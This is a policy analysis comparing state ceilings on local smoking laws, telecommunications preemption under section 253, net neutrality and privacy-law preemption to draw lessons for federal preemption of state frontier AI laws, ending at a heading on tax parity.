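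At the end of 2001, 18 states had ceilings on local smoking rules. By the end of 2009, legislators or voters had fully removed seven. The South Carolina ruling ended an eighth, and North Carolina had lifted its ceiling for government workplaces only. The table combines Mowery and colleagues' figures for how long each ceiling had been in force with repeal dates from the CDC and from Chakraborty and colleagues. Chakraborty and colleagues' count of later local laws runs to 2021.

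| State | In force from about | Ended | Years | Local smoke-free workplace laws afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi (government buildings only) | 2000 | 2007 | 7 | 55 |
| Delaware | 1994 | 2002 | 8 | 1 |
| Louisiana | 1993 | 2006 | 13 | 15 |
| Illinois | 1990 | 2005 | 15 | 27 |
| Nevada (by ballot measure) | 1991 | 2006 | 15 | 0 |
| Iowa | 1990 | 2008 | 18 | 2 |
| New Jersey | 1986 | 2006 | 20 | 1 |

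The state ceilings on local tobacco laws that have ended lasted a median of 15 years. This understates how long ceilings last because it leaves out those that survived. Florida's dates from about 1985 and was still in force in 2021. By comparison, Arkansas took about a year to loosen its 2023 limits on local regulation of crypto mining.

Few local laws followed when Delaware, Iowa and New Jersey repealed preemption. One likely reason is that they passed statewide smoking laws at the same time, which left cities less to do. Repeal can therefore have an effect even if no city passes its own law.

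The repeals were also concentrated in a few years. The CDC reported almost no progress from 1999 to 2004 towards ending state bans on stronger local smoking rules. Over the next five years, the number of states with such a ban fell from 19 to 12. ISHN's *Southeastern states resist smoke free laws*, reporting CDC figures for 2016, put the number at eight. State bans on other kinds of local tobacco rules changed little. Of the 21 states that barred localities from restricting young people's access to tobacco at some point between 1999 and 2021, 18 did so for the whole period.

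Washington State's supreme court ruled in 2005 that state law preempted stricter local smoking rules. Voters banned smoking in most public places and workplaces that same year, but their measure didn't mention preemption, so it remained in force. Rhode Island and Montana had set end dates for their preemption provisions and, unlike Congress in 1969, let them lapse. Rhode Island's expired in 2006 and Montana's in 2009, when an exemption for bars and casinos also ended.

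### Effects on smoke-free workplaces and on smoking

The effect of a ceiling is hard to measure because states that adopt one may differ in other relevant ways, such as their politics or smoking rates. Mowery and colleagues used a large national survey from 2001 and 2002, before any state had a comprehensive smoke-free law. In states with ceilings, 69.1% of indoor workers had a completely smoke-free workplace, compared with 72.4% in other states. After they adjusted for cigarette taxes, state smoking laws, region and personal characteristics, the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06).

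States without ceilings on local smoking laws averaged 80.8 local ordinances, against 34.8 in states with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant because the numbers varied so much between states. California alone had 706. The clearest difference was in the opinions of current smokers, of whom 35.6% favoured indoor smoking bans in states with ceilings and 44.1% in states without. The researchers suggest that local debates about smoking and the experience of living under a ban increase smokers' support for bans. But the data come from a single point in time, so it is equally possible that ceilings passed more easily where smokers were already more hostile to bans.

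An Oregon study avoids some of these problems by comparing communities within one state. Oregon barred stricter local ordinances but exempted those already in force. Stark and colleagues, whose work Mowery and colleagues describe, tested nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers for a carcinogen specific to tobacco. Levels were higher among workers in preempted communities than in those that had kept their own stricter rules. The tests measured exposure directly, but communities that had acted early may also have had less smoking to begin with.

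Chakraborty and colleagues followed 18 states from 1999 to 2021. They estimated that state preemption of stronger local workplace smoking rules was associated with about 0.37 fewer localities per state adopting such a rule each year. The result fell just short of statistical significance when they used the percentage of localities instead. Their comparison also left out states that never had preemption. Preemption rarely blocked all local laws. In Michigan, for example, where it covered only restaurants and bars, 20 localities passed workplace laws.

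The evidence on smoking itself is weaker. *State preemption of smoke-free air laws*, a conference abstract, compared quitting in three surveys between 1991 and 2011, allowing for fixed differences between states. Young people in states that fully barred stronger local laws were slightly less likely to have quit but no less likely to have tried. One adult survey showed the opposite pattern, and the other showed small drops in both quitting and attempts to quit. None of the drops exceeded 2.5%. The state laws probably slowed the spread of smoke-free workplaces, but it is much less certain how many people kept smoking because of them.

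### The case for uniform tobacco rules

A restaurant owner in a smoke-free town may reasonably worry that smokers will eat in the next town. A statewide rule solves that problem whether it is strict or weak. By the end of 2009, Utah and Washington each had both a comprehensive smoke-free law and a ban on stronger local laws.

Leaving tobacco rules to cities also leaves people less protected where their cities do nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study which found that richer, whiter and more urban places in California did more to close loopholes in the state's smoking law. Research on local laws that raised the tobacco age to 21 likewise found lower coverage in counties with more poverty and more Black residents. These findings favour strong state or national rules that localities can exceed.

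The argument for barring stricter local laws is stronger when a company sells the same product everywhere. Oliva and Langer (2022) studied local rules on cigar packs and flavours and describe a patchwork that makes compliance very difficult, confuses consumers and rewards sellers for exploiting the differences between places. In their view, the existing preemption clauses have failed to fix this.

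### How well the comparison fits AI

Frontier AI models are more like cigarette packs than restaurants because a developer usually offers the same model in every state, so one state's requirement can shape the national product. A restaurant only has to follow the smoking rule of its own town. AI companies therefore have a better argument for uniformity than the opponents of city smoking ordinances had. But the 1965 act combined its ceiling on state requirements with a national warning. A ceiling on AI laws without any federal duty would resemble the states' weak smoking laws more than the cigarette acts.

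The evidence of harm also differs, though less than it might seem. Researchers had published more than 7,000 works on smoking and health by 1962, but the danger of secondhand smoke took longer to establish. The Surgeon General's 1982 report found the evidence insufficient to conclude that secondhand smoke caused disease. A National Cancer Institute monograph from 2000 dates the end of genuine controversy to 1986. Michigan and Florida adopted their ceilings before then, but most of the other states in the 2001 count adopted theirs afterwards.

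Some of the harms that legislators fear from frontier AI have not happened yet. Opponents of early regulation can therefore reasonably argue, as the tobacco industry could not by the 1990s, that a rule written now could target the wrong danger. The same uncertainty is a reason to be careful with ceilings, because the state ceilings on smoking rules show that a limit adopted before the evidence is available can stay in force long after, and 15 years is a very long time in a field that changes as fast as AI.

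Cities led on smoking, and many states passed comprehensive laws only after numerous communities had done so. On frontier AI, the states have led, so a federal ban on stricter state laws would matter far more than a state ban on stricter city laws. Opponents also could not undo a federal ban one state at a time, as they did with state bans on local smoking laws after Delaware repealed its own in 2002, and they would have no new state laws to show how stricter rules work in practice.

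## Telecommunications: neutrality rules, city networks and net neutrality

The cigarette acts limited state rules on particular subjects. Congress took a broader approach to the telephone industry in 1996, when many places still had a single local phone company and some states protected it from competition. Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act preempts state and local rules on any subject if they keep a company from offering telecommunications service, but a kind of non-discrimination clause leaves in force many rules that treat competitors equally.

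### What counts as prohibiting service

Section 253, in the U.S. Code, bars any state or local requirement that would "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide telecommunications service. States may protect public safety, consumers and service quality through rules that are necessary and "competitively neutral". States and cities may also manage their streets and charge companies for using them, if the charges are fair, public and non-discriminatory. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can preempt rules that break these limits. The FCC's *Build America* (2026), a proposal for new rules under section 253, gives past examples of such rules, including state laws that granted exclusive franchises or shielded rural phone companies from competitors.

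Courts have easily applied the neutrality condition when two companies sell the same service. White Plains, New York, wanted 5% of a new phone company's revenue but charged the established company, Verizon, no such fee. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that this was not competitively neutral. Verizon was the obvious company to compare with the new one, but an AI case would rarely offer such a clear comparison.

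The phrase "effect of prohibiting" has caused more trouble. Suppose a city charges $1,000 a year for each antenna on a lamp post. A phone company can pay, so the fee doesn't literally prohibit anything. In a 2008 case about San Diego County, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) required an actual or effective prohibition, not just the possibility of one. The FCC asks instead whether a rule "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal environment. Under that test, a high fee could count as an effective prohibition even if every company paid it.

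In 2018 the FCC applied its test to small cells, the compact antennas that 5G networks need in large numbers. It limited city fees to roughly what the antennas cost the city and presumed that $270 a year per antenna was acceptable. It also gave cities 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. It reasoned in part that money a company spends on fees in one city is not available to build a network in another.

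The Ninth Circuit upheld most of this in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). One judge would have rejected the ban on fees above cost, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *FCC's One-Touch Make-Ready Pole Attachment Rules Upheld* (2020).

But the court struck down an FCC rule that a city's appearance requirements for small cells be "no more burdensome" than those for other infrastructure. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds FCC Orders Designed to Promote 5G Network Deployment* explains that the related wireless statute bars cities only from "unreasonably" discriminating. A city might have a good reason to treat hundreds of new antennas differently from a few old utility boxes, but the FCC's rule prohibited more burdensome requirements whatever the reason.

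The same difference could decide whether a frontier AI law survives a non-discrimination clause. If the clause forbids only unreasonable discrimination, a state can argue that the most capable models pose risks that ordinary software does not. If the clause requires AI rules to be no more burdensome than the rules for other software, that argument may not help.

The FCC now wants similar limits for cables. Under its June 2026 proposal, it would presume that a city violates section 253 if the city takes more than 120 days to act on an application or charges more than its costs. In support, T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 70 people in 13 departments review each application for fibre-optic cable. Cities answered that companies cause some of the delays, and that Congress required cities to act within a reasonable time in the wireless statute but not in section 253. According to Davis Wright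 Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), the final proposal dropped a provision that would have let a city defend itself by showing that it legitimately needed longer. The reply comment period ended on November 5.

If Congress borrowed the phrase "effect of prohibiting" for an AI statute, which frontier AI laws it preempted would depend heavily on the reading courts adopted. An audit that costs a large developer a small part of its revenue would not prohibit the developer from offering a model. It is much harder to predict whether courts would find that the audit "materially inhibits" the developer, particularly if competitors below the law's revenue threshold don't need one.

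### State limits on city broadband networks

Section 253 protects "any entity", and cities that sold telecommunications service hoped the phrase included them. Many cities already owned electric utilities, and from the 1990s some used them to offer phone, cable or internet service, often in places that private companies served poorly.

Private providers objected that a city can tax its competitors, issue their permits and usually borrow more cheaply. In 2002 ALEC adopted a model bill, the Municipal Telecommunications Private Industry Safeguards Act, which required cities to hold hearings and commission a feasibility study before offering service, and restricted their use of other public money to subsidise it. These are reasonable protections for taxpayers, but each one also gives an established company time and opportunity to stop a competitor.

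By 2016, more than 20 states restricted or prohibited city networks, according to a review by the Education Commission of the States reported in Campus Technology's *Laws Prohibit or Restrict Municipal Broadband Networks in 20-Plus States* (2016). Six states required a local referendum, and three confined public providers to their existing territory. *The State of State Preemption*, published by Community Networks, a site that advocates public networks, attributes many of the restrictions to lobbying by large telecommunications companies. It is less clear how many came from ALEC's model bill. Some are older than the bill, including a 1997 Missouri law that barred cities from selling most telecommunications services and Utah's 2001 law, which has requirements similar to the bill's.

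Missouri's city-owned utilities argued that section 253 preempted the 1997 law because the law prohibited an "entity" from providing service. The Supreme Court disagreed 8–1 in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Cities get their powers from the state, so the Court wanted a clear statement from Congress before it would read "any entity" as giving cities rights against their own state. Justice David Souter also pointed out that the cities' reading would have odd results. For example, a state that let its cities enter the market might be unable to withdraw that permission.

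The FCC had refused to preempt the Missouri law, but in 2015 it voted three to two to preempt limits on city networks in Tennessee and North Carolina. It relied on a different statute, which directs it to encourage broadband by removing barriers to investment. Chattanooga's city-owned electric utility offered very fast internet service that neighbouring communities wanted, but Tennessee law confined the service to the area where the utility sold electricity. Wilson, North Carolina, faced a similar limit under a 2011 law that Time Warner Cable had supported. In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit reversed the FCC's decision because the statute did not clearly state that the agency could override a state's limits on its own cities. Wilson had by then extended its network to the small town of Pinetops, which nearly lost the service before the state legislature passed an exception.

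City networks often charge less than their competitors, but not all of them pay for themselves. *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl 2018) compared entry-level prices in 27 communities and found that the public network was cheapest in 23 of them when prices were averaged over four years. *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo and Pfenninger 2017) examined the finances of 20 city fibre projects and found that eleven were losing cash and only two were on track to repay their debts within the expected life of the network. Both studies covered only networks that cities had built, so neither measured the effect of state restrictions. *State Broadband Policy* (Whitacre and Gallardo 2020) compared counties over several years and estimated that restrictions lowered broadband availability by about three percentage points. That estimate may partly reflect other differences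 between states, but a modest effect is plausible because most places would not have built a network anyway.

Some states have since loosened or repealed their restrictions. Community Networks counted 19 states with significant restrictions in March 2020 and 17 the next year, after Arkansas and Washington loosened theirs during the pandemic. Colorado ended its referendum requirement in 2023. By then, more than 120 communities had voted to opt out of the state's limits, according to Community Networks. Minnesota followed in 2024, repealing laws that included a telephone law more than a century old. That left 16 states with restrictions. Other groups count more states because they include weaker obstacles, and Community Networks' *Preemption Detente* criticizes one widely quoted list for still including California after the state had removed its restriction.

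Minnesota replaced its limits on city networks with a non-discrimination clause. According to *Another US state repeals law that protected ISPs from municipal competition* (2024), cities there may not give their own networks better terms for permits or for the use of streets and public equipment than private companies get. They must also separate the staff who regulate providers from the staff who run the city's network. The clause addresses the companies' complaint about unfair competition without keeping cities out of the market, and it gives courts a clear test, which is whether private companies get terms as good as the city's own network.

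### Net neutrality and the cost of giving up authority

Net neutrality is a non-discrimination rule that forbids companies providing internet access from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or charging websites for faster delivery. Supporters worry that providers would otherwise favour their own services, while opponents argue that the rule discourages investment in networks.

The FCC's power to impose net neutrality depends on how federal law classifies broadband. Title II of the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate a "telecommunications service" closely, much as it regulates telephone companies. The FCC has far less power over an "information service", a category meant for services such as email and websites. In 2015 the FCC put broadband under Title II and adopted net neutrality rules. An order it released in 2018 reversed both decisions and included a Preemption Directive, which barred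 states from adopting any rule that the FCC had repealed or chosen not to impose, or any stricter one.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the FCC drop its own rules but struck down the directive. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *US Court of Appeals Issues Net Neutrality Decision* (2019), the FCC had "not shown legal authority" for it. The court found neither express nor ancillary authority. Express authority would have come from a provision that let the FCC regulate broadband in this way, but the FCC had just moved broadband out of Title II. Ancillary authority lets the FCC regulate something closely connected to a task Congress has assigned it, and the FCC could not name such a task. The FCC also argued that nobody can separate traffic within a state from traffic that crosses state lines. That would have been a reason to use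 an existing power over both kinds of traffic, but it couldn't give the FCC that power.

The FCC had relied on the idea that a federal decision to leave a service unregulated is itself a policy that states must respect. *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*, published by the Federalist Society, describes this as the FCC's long-standing approach to information services. A good argument for it is that a provider runs one network across many states, and a national choice of light regulation has little effect if California can reverse it. One of the three *Mozilla* judges dissented on this point. The Eighth Circuit had also accepted the idea in 2018, when it stopped Minnesota from regulating an internet-based phone service.

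The *Mozilla* ruling covered only the blanket directive, so states could not be sure their own laws were safe. *Administrative Law Recent Case*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, warned that the FCC's order might still defeat state net neutrality laws "if challenged one by one". The first major test was California's law, which the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The industry argued that the law conflicted with the federal policy of light regulation, but the court held that an agency's policy preference cannot preempt state law on a subject the agency has no power to regulate.

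New York went further and regulated prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 requires providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for no more than $15 a month, or a faster one for $20. A trial court blocked the act, but the Second Circuit reversed 2–1 in April 2024. The majority reasoned that the FCC had given up the power to set broadband prices when it took broadband out of Title II, and with it the power to stop New York from setting them. The dissenting judge thought Congress had reserved the pricing of interstate communications for the federal government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the act took effect in January 2025. AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in New York rather than comply.

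In all three cases, internet providers had supported or relied on federal deregulation and then found that it left them open to state regulation. The FCC tried to regain its authority in 2024 by returning broadband to Title II. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is an information service under the statute itself, so the FCC cannot recover those powers by reclassifying it. The FCC's 2026 proposal takes another approach, describing state price regulation of broadband as a burden on companies that use the same cables for telephone service, which section 253 does protect. But the proposed rule concerns permit delays and fees, so it's doubtful that the rule would apply to New York's act.

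### What this means for agencies and AI

A federal agency generally cannot stop states from regulating something the agency has no power to regulate itself. Where Congress has given the agency power, it can preempt state law without a new statute. For instance, Congress has long given the FCC authority over when phone companies may discontinue service, and in 2026 the FCC concluded that its rules for retiring old telephone services override conflicting state requirements.

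The FCC has much weaker grounds for preempting state AI laws. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that section 253 might apply to some of them (Route Fifty, *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, 2025). The FCC then asked the public whether such laws effectively prohibit telecommunications service. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that federal law defines telecommunications as sending a user's information without changing it, while a chatbot generates new information (States of Arizona, California, et al., *Reply Comments of the States*, 2025). They concluded that AI is an information service and that *Mozilla* settles the matter. They also argued that AI companies are customers of telecommunications networks, and that nobody had shown how a state AI law keeps a network out of the market.

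*Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, also considers ancillary authority. In 2005 a court held that the FCC could not require television sets to have copy protection, because its general authority over broadcasting did not cover what a device does after it receives the signal. An AI model that answers a question sent over the internet is at least as far removed from the transmission.

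Businesses have a narrower argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the FCC that inconsistent state AI rules raise costs and delay broadband construction, and the trade association INCOMPAS noted that networks use AI to detect spam and route calls. If a state banned AI from routing calls, a phone company might well have a case under section 253. A law requiring frontier model developers to publish safety plans is different because it doesn't regulate how anyone runs a network. None of the four main proposals in the FCC's June 2026 notice concerns state AI laws.

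A similar question came up in the FCC's proceeding on wireless networks, where 19 states objected in *Reply Comments* (States of California, Colorado, et al., 2026). FedScoop reported that Carr also told Congress the FCC would open a third proceeding, on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The December 2025 executive order had requested that proceeding. The standard would overlap with frontier AI laws far more than rules about cables do, because many of those laws require developers to report or disclose information. But the FCC would first need authority over AI developers, and neither section 253 nor an executive order provides it.

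The FTC is in a better position because its power over deceptive business practices covers most AI companies. In July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about state laws that affect AI outputs, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FTC (2026) argued that such a law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A state law that forced a company to deceive its customers might well conflict with the federal ban on deception, but a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident does not. A policy statement also lacks the legal force of a regulation, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. The statement may still discourage a state that wants to avoid a lawsuit.

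These limits don't apply to Congress, which can bar states from regulating an activity even as it deregulates that activity. In 1978, for example, it phased out federal control of air fares and barred states from setting their own.

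## Privacy: a weak template in the states and repeated attempts at a federal ceiling

In December 2003, Congress displaced most state rules on commercial email, about two weeks before the strictest of them was due to take effect. It has since tried and failed several times to pass a national law on personal data that would also displace state laws. Meanwhile, about twenty states have passed general privacy laws. Most follow a template that large technology companies supported and that Amazon reportedly turned into Virginia's law.

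### The spam ceiling of 2003

California's opt-in law, S.B. 186, would have barred companies from sending advertising email to people in the state who had not agreed to receive it, except existing customers. Marketers lobbied hard for a federal law that would preempt it before it took effect, as *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) recounts. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and both laws took effect on January 1, 2004. The federal act's opt-out rule lets a company email anyone until that person asks it to stop.

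The act preempts any state rule that "expressly regulates" the sending of commercial email (U.S. Code, 2010). Its savings clause preserves state rules against falsity or deception in those messages, along with laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law. More than 35 states already had spam laws, many of which let recipients sue, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004). California's ban is still in the state code, as section 17529.2 of the Business and Professions Code, which does not mention the federal act.

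Retailers and customers are still litigating what CAN-SPAM's savings clause covers. Washington State bans misleading email subject lines, and a 2025 ruling by its supreme court led to many class actions against national chains. The chains argued that CAN-SPAM preempts the claims. Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN‑SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026) describes several federal trial courts that rejected this defence and let the suits proceed. A state can therefore punish a shop for advertising a week-long sale as ending tonight, but it cannot stop the shop from sending truthful unsolicited advertising emails.

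An email address does not show where its owner lives, which is a good argument for uniform rules. The judges in the Washington cases gave less weight to a related complaint about cost, holding that having to tailor subject lines or filter mailing lists by state does not substantially burden interstate commerce.

A federal AI act with the same wording would displace frontier AI laws, which expressly regulate the development of AI.

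### Federal privacy laws that set floors

Congress has usually left the states more room to legislate on privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) explains that federal privacy statutes each cover one industry or kind of data, and that most set floors, which states may exceed. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a state health-privacy law stays in force if it is "more stringent" than the federal rules. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial companies, likewise preserves a state law that a federal regulator finds more protective of consumers.

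Gramm-Leach-Bliley requires banks to let customers opt out before sharing their information with outside companies. In 2003, California passed a stricter law requiring banks to get customers' consent first. That law could take effect because the federal rule was a floor that states could exceed. California also passed an opt-in rule for advertising email that year, but a federal preemption clause kept it from taking effect.

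The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally allows stricter state laws but preempts them on listed topics, according to *US federal privacy preemption part 2* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On those topics, a 1996 amendment bars any state "requirement or prohibition", the same phrase Congress had used for cigarette advertising. Courts have read the clause narrowly. Nevada, for example, made debt collectors notify people and wait 60 days before reporting a medical debt to a credit bureau. A federal appeals court let the law stand in 2023 because the federal act requires collectors to report debts accurately but doesn't address when they must do so.

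Even a federal law that sets only a floor can lead to litigation over preemption. The federal children's online privacy act preempts only "inconsistent" state laws, and only government officials can enforce it. Courts disagree about whether it is inconsistent with the act for families to sue under state law over conduct the act already forbids.

### Virginia's law and how it was written

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, passed in 2021, was based on a Washington State bill that never passed. While the Virginia bill was pending, the digital-rights group EFF called it "very weak" and noted that Microsoft and Amazon had both testified for it. Later that year, *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, a Reuters investigation that drew on confidential company documents, reported that Amazon had written the Virginia bill after increasing its political donations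 in the state tenfold over several years. Both accounts of the bill's origin could be true if Amazon adapted the Washington text, but they don't establish who wrote which clause.

Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2307* lists 17 organisations that disclosed lobbying on the House version of Virginia's privacy bill, including Google, JPMorgan Chase, Volkswagen and the US Chamber of Commerce. No consumer group is on the list, but lobbyists in Virginia don't have to name the bills they work on. Consumer groups did object in public. In *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021), the Consumer Federation of America said that the bill offered "an illusion of privacy".

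Virginia's privacy law lets residents see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. They can opt out of its sale, its use for targeted advertising, and automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions. A company needs consent before it processes sensitive data, such as health records or precise location. It may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it discloses, but it chooses those purposes itself, so a broadly worded privacy policy lets it collect a great deal.

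Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Companies also have a right to cure. If a company keeps selling a customer's data after the customer has opted out, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 30 days, and cannot sue if it fixes the problem in that time. This rule is sensible for honest mistakes by small firms, but it also lets a company ignore the law until the attorney general notices.

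### Compared with California and Illinois

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and voters expanded it in 2020. Illinois has had a much narrower law on biometric data since 2008.

| | Virginia | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Most personal data | Most personal data | Biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans |
| Sensitive or biometric data | Consent first | Right to limit its use afterwards | Written consent first |
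| Public enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a privacy agency | None specific to the act |
| Private lawsuits | No | Only after certain data breaches | Yes |

Virginia's law is stricter than California's on sensitive data. But California has a privacy agency that can write new rules as technology changes, while in Virginia only the legislature can. A 2023 California law also directs the agency to let residents ask every registered data broker to delete their records with a single request.

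The Illinois law shows how much private lawsuits can add to enforcement, and why businesses fear them. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a single class action over face recognition in photographs. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, had estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints. The legislature limited the damages the next year.

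### The spread of the template and later amendments

By April 2026, nineteen states, starting with Virginia, had passed privacy laws based on the Washington framework, according to Kerry (2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*). Kerry credits Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum with finding that California's is the only comprehensive state privacy law that does not follow the framework, and that the laws share much of their language even where they differ in substance.

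Some states passed weaker versions of Virginia's law. Iowa gives companies 90 days to cure a violation, and neither Iowa nor Utah requires them to minimise the data they collect. Other states passed stricter versions. Colorado's attorney general can write regulations, and Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data.

Issue One (2023), a group that campaigns for political reform, examined seven states and argues that lobbyists had an easy time in Alaska and Utah because their legislatures are small and part-time. This fits the research on legislative capacity and copying. The group also found that opposition from technology and health-care companies steadily weakened a strong bill in Connecticut.

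Many of the laws based on the weak template have since changed, which suggests that it did not lock states in. New Hampshire banned the sale of children's personal data in June 2026, and EPIC's *New Hampshire Bans the Sale of Childrens’ Data* (2026) names Delaware, Connecticut, Maryland, Utah and Virginia itself as other states that recently strengthened their laws. Kerry now groups Connecticut with Maryland as states that limit data collection to what a product or service needs, regardless of the privacy policy. Montana included an improvement in its original law by setting the right to cure to expire on April 1, 2026.

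These changes came within about five years of Virginia's law, whereas state ceilings on local smoking rules lasted a median of 15 years. The changes probably came sooner because the privacy template does not restrict later legislation. A state that wants stricter rules can add them without first repealing anything.

The template's approach to enforcement has nevertheless lasted. The amendments have added protections for children and for particular kinds of data, but the state framework still excludes private lawsuits. It is hard to know whether the template caused this, since without it some of these states might have passed a stronger law and others no law at all.

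### California's one-way lock

California voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020, creating the state's privacy agency and expanding its 2018 privacy law. The measure's backers feared the legislature would water down that law.

Under California's constitution, the legislature can amend a voter-approved statute without another popular vote only if the statute itself allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments by a simple majority if they are consistent with and further its purpose of protecting privacy. Legislators can therefore strengthen the law on their own but need voter approval to weaken it.

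Proposition 24 makes weak rules harder to pass, unlike most clauses that would restrain AI regulation, which make strict rules harder to pass. A ballot measure can also obstruct strict rules. On the same day, California's voters approved Proposition 22, which was backed by Uber, Lyft and other app companies and kept their drivers classed as independent contractors. Most amendments to it require a seven-eighths vote in each chamber. An AI company or a safety group could write a ballot measure on frontier models with similar limits on amendment.

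Proposition 24's limit on amendments has weak points too. Some amendments help privacy in one respect and harm it in another, and a court may have to decide whether they further the measure's purpose. The limit also does not bind Congress, which gave Californians a strong reason to watch the federal bills closely.

### Why the federal bills of 2022 and 2024 failed

Businesses want one national rule, and many want to keep individuals from suing them. Consumer groups want strong rights, a way to enforce them in court, and freedom for states to go further. In 2020, Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution proposed a compromise in which Congress would preempt most state privacy laws but create strong protections and a limited right to sue.

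The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 followed this plan. It would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions, a phrase that courts read fairly narrowly. A long savings clause also preserved state laws on general consumer protection, data-breach notices, and employee and health privacy, along with the Illinois biometric law and the right to sue over data breaches under California law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2 in July. But the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with California leaders who objected to the preemption and never brought the bill to a vote of the full House.

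The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 kept the same general structure but didn't expressly preserve the Illinois law or lawsuits over data breaches under California law, though people could still have obtained those remedies in certain cases. California's privacy agency opposed preemption, arguing that states should be free to act as "laboratories" for new protections. The US Chamber of Commerce answered that small businesses might find it impossible to comply with a patchwork of state laws.

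The bill collapsed in June 2024, before the full House committee could vote on it. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, opposed letting individuals sue under it, and House Republican leaders reportedly would not take it up. The loss of a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data did as much damage. The House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, dropped the ban to satisfy members of her own party, and many groups and Democrats then withdrew their support.

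### The state template becomes a federal bill

In 2026 House Republicans abandoned the trade and based their bill on state laws instead. The SECURE Data Act, introduced in April, generally follows the Washington and Virginia models, according to DLA Piper's *Comprehensive federal privacy legislation introduced* (2026). It would let consumers opt out of data sales and targeted advertising and require companies to get consent for sensitive data, but it would not let individuals sue. IAPP's *SECURE Data Act* reports that the drafters defend the lack of private lawsuits by noting that the state framework doesn't allow them either.

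The bill would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court has called such language "deliberately expansive", and it is much broader than the phrase "covered by" in the earlier bills. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* warns that the clause could displace even negligence claims over poor data security. At a June hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and California's one-step deletion, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). He also listed state laws on wiretapping, robocalls and children's online safety among those affected. Pallone opposes the bill, but the clause is broad enough to make most of his predictions plausible.

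If Congress enacted the bill, states could no longer strengthen weak privacy laws by amending them. The Virginia template left states free to adopt stronger protections, but the bill would make much the same terms the most that any state could require. Hawaii's consumer-protection office objected that the bill would limit the legislature's ability to address new technologies that affect privacy (Maui Now, *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026).

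Supporters have a good argument that a federal law would protect people whose states have no privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee that held the hearing, said that 22 states had such laws, which leaves out residents of the other 28. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* adds that expert agencies enforce rules more consistently than private suits, which can divert money from compliance. But Congress could give those residents the same rights with a floor that states could exceed, which Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* describes as the Democrats' preference. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on the cost to companies of following different state rules, which the states' shared framework already reduces.

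Kerry thinks the political problem has become harder since 2022 because many more states now have laws that their officials want to protect. Some of those officials would accept preemption on the right terms. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to support a federal law at least as protective as Colorado's. *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (July 2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argued that both parties should compromise because neither could pass a law alone, whoever won the November elections.

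The bill was still in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A narrower bill may have a better chance. In June, House members of both parties agreed on a children's internet safety bill with privacy and data-broker provisions and planned changes to address Democrats' concerns about state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

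The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in late October, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). A September list included 49 privacy proposals from that Congress. Two of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, had become law.

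## Tax parity: from the Internet Tax Freedom Act to ALEC's AI tax bill

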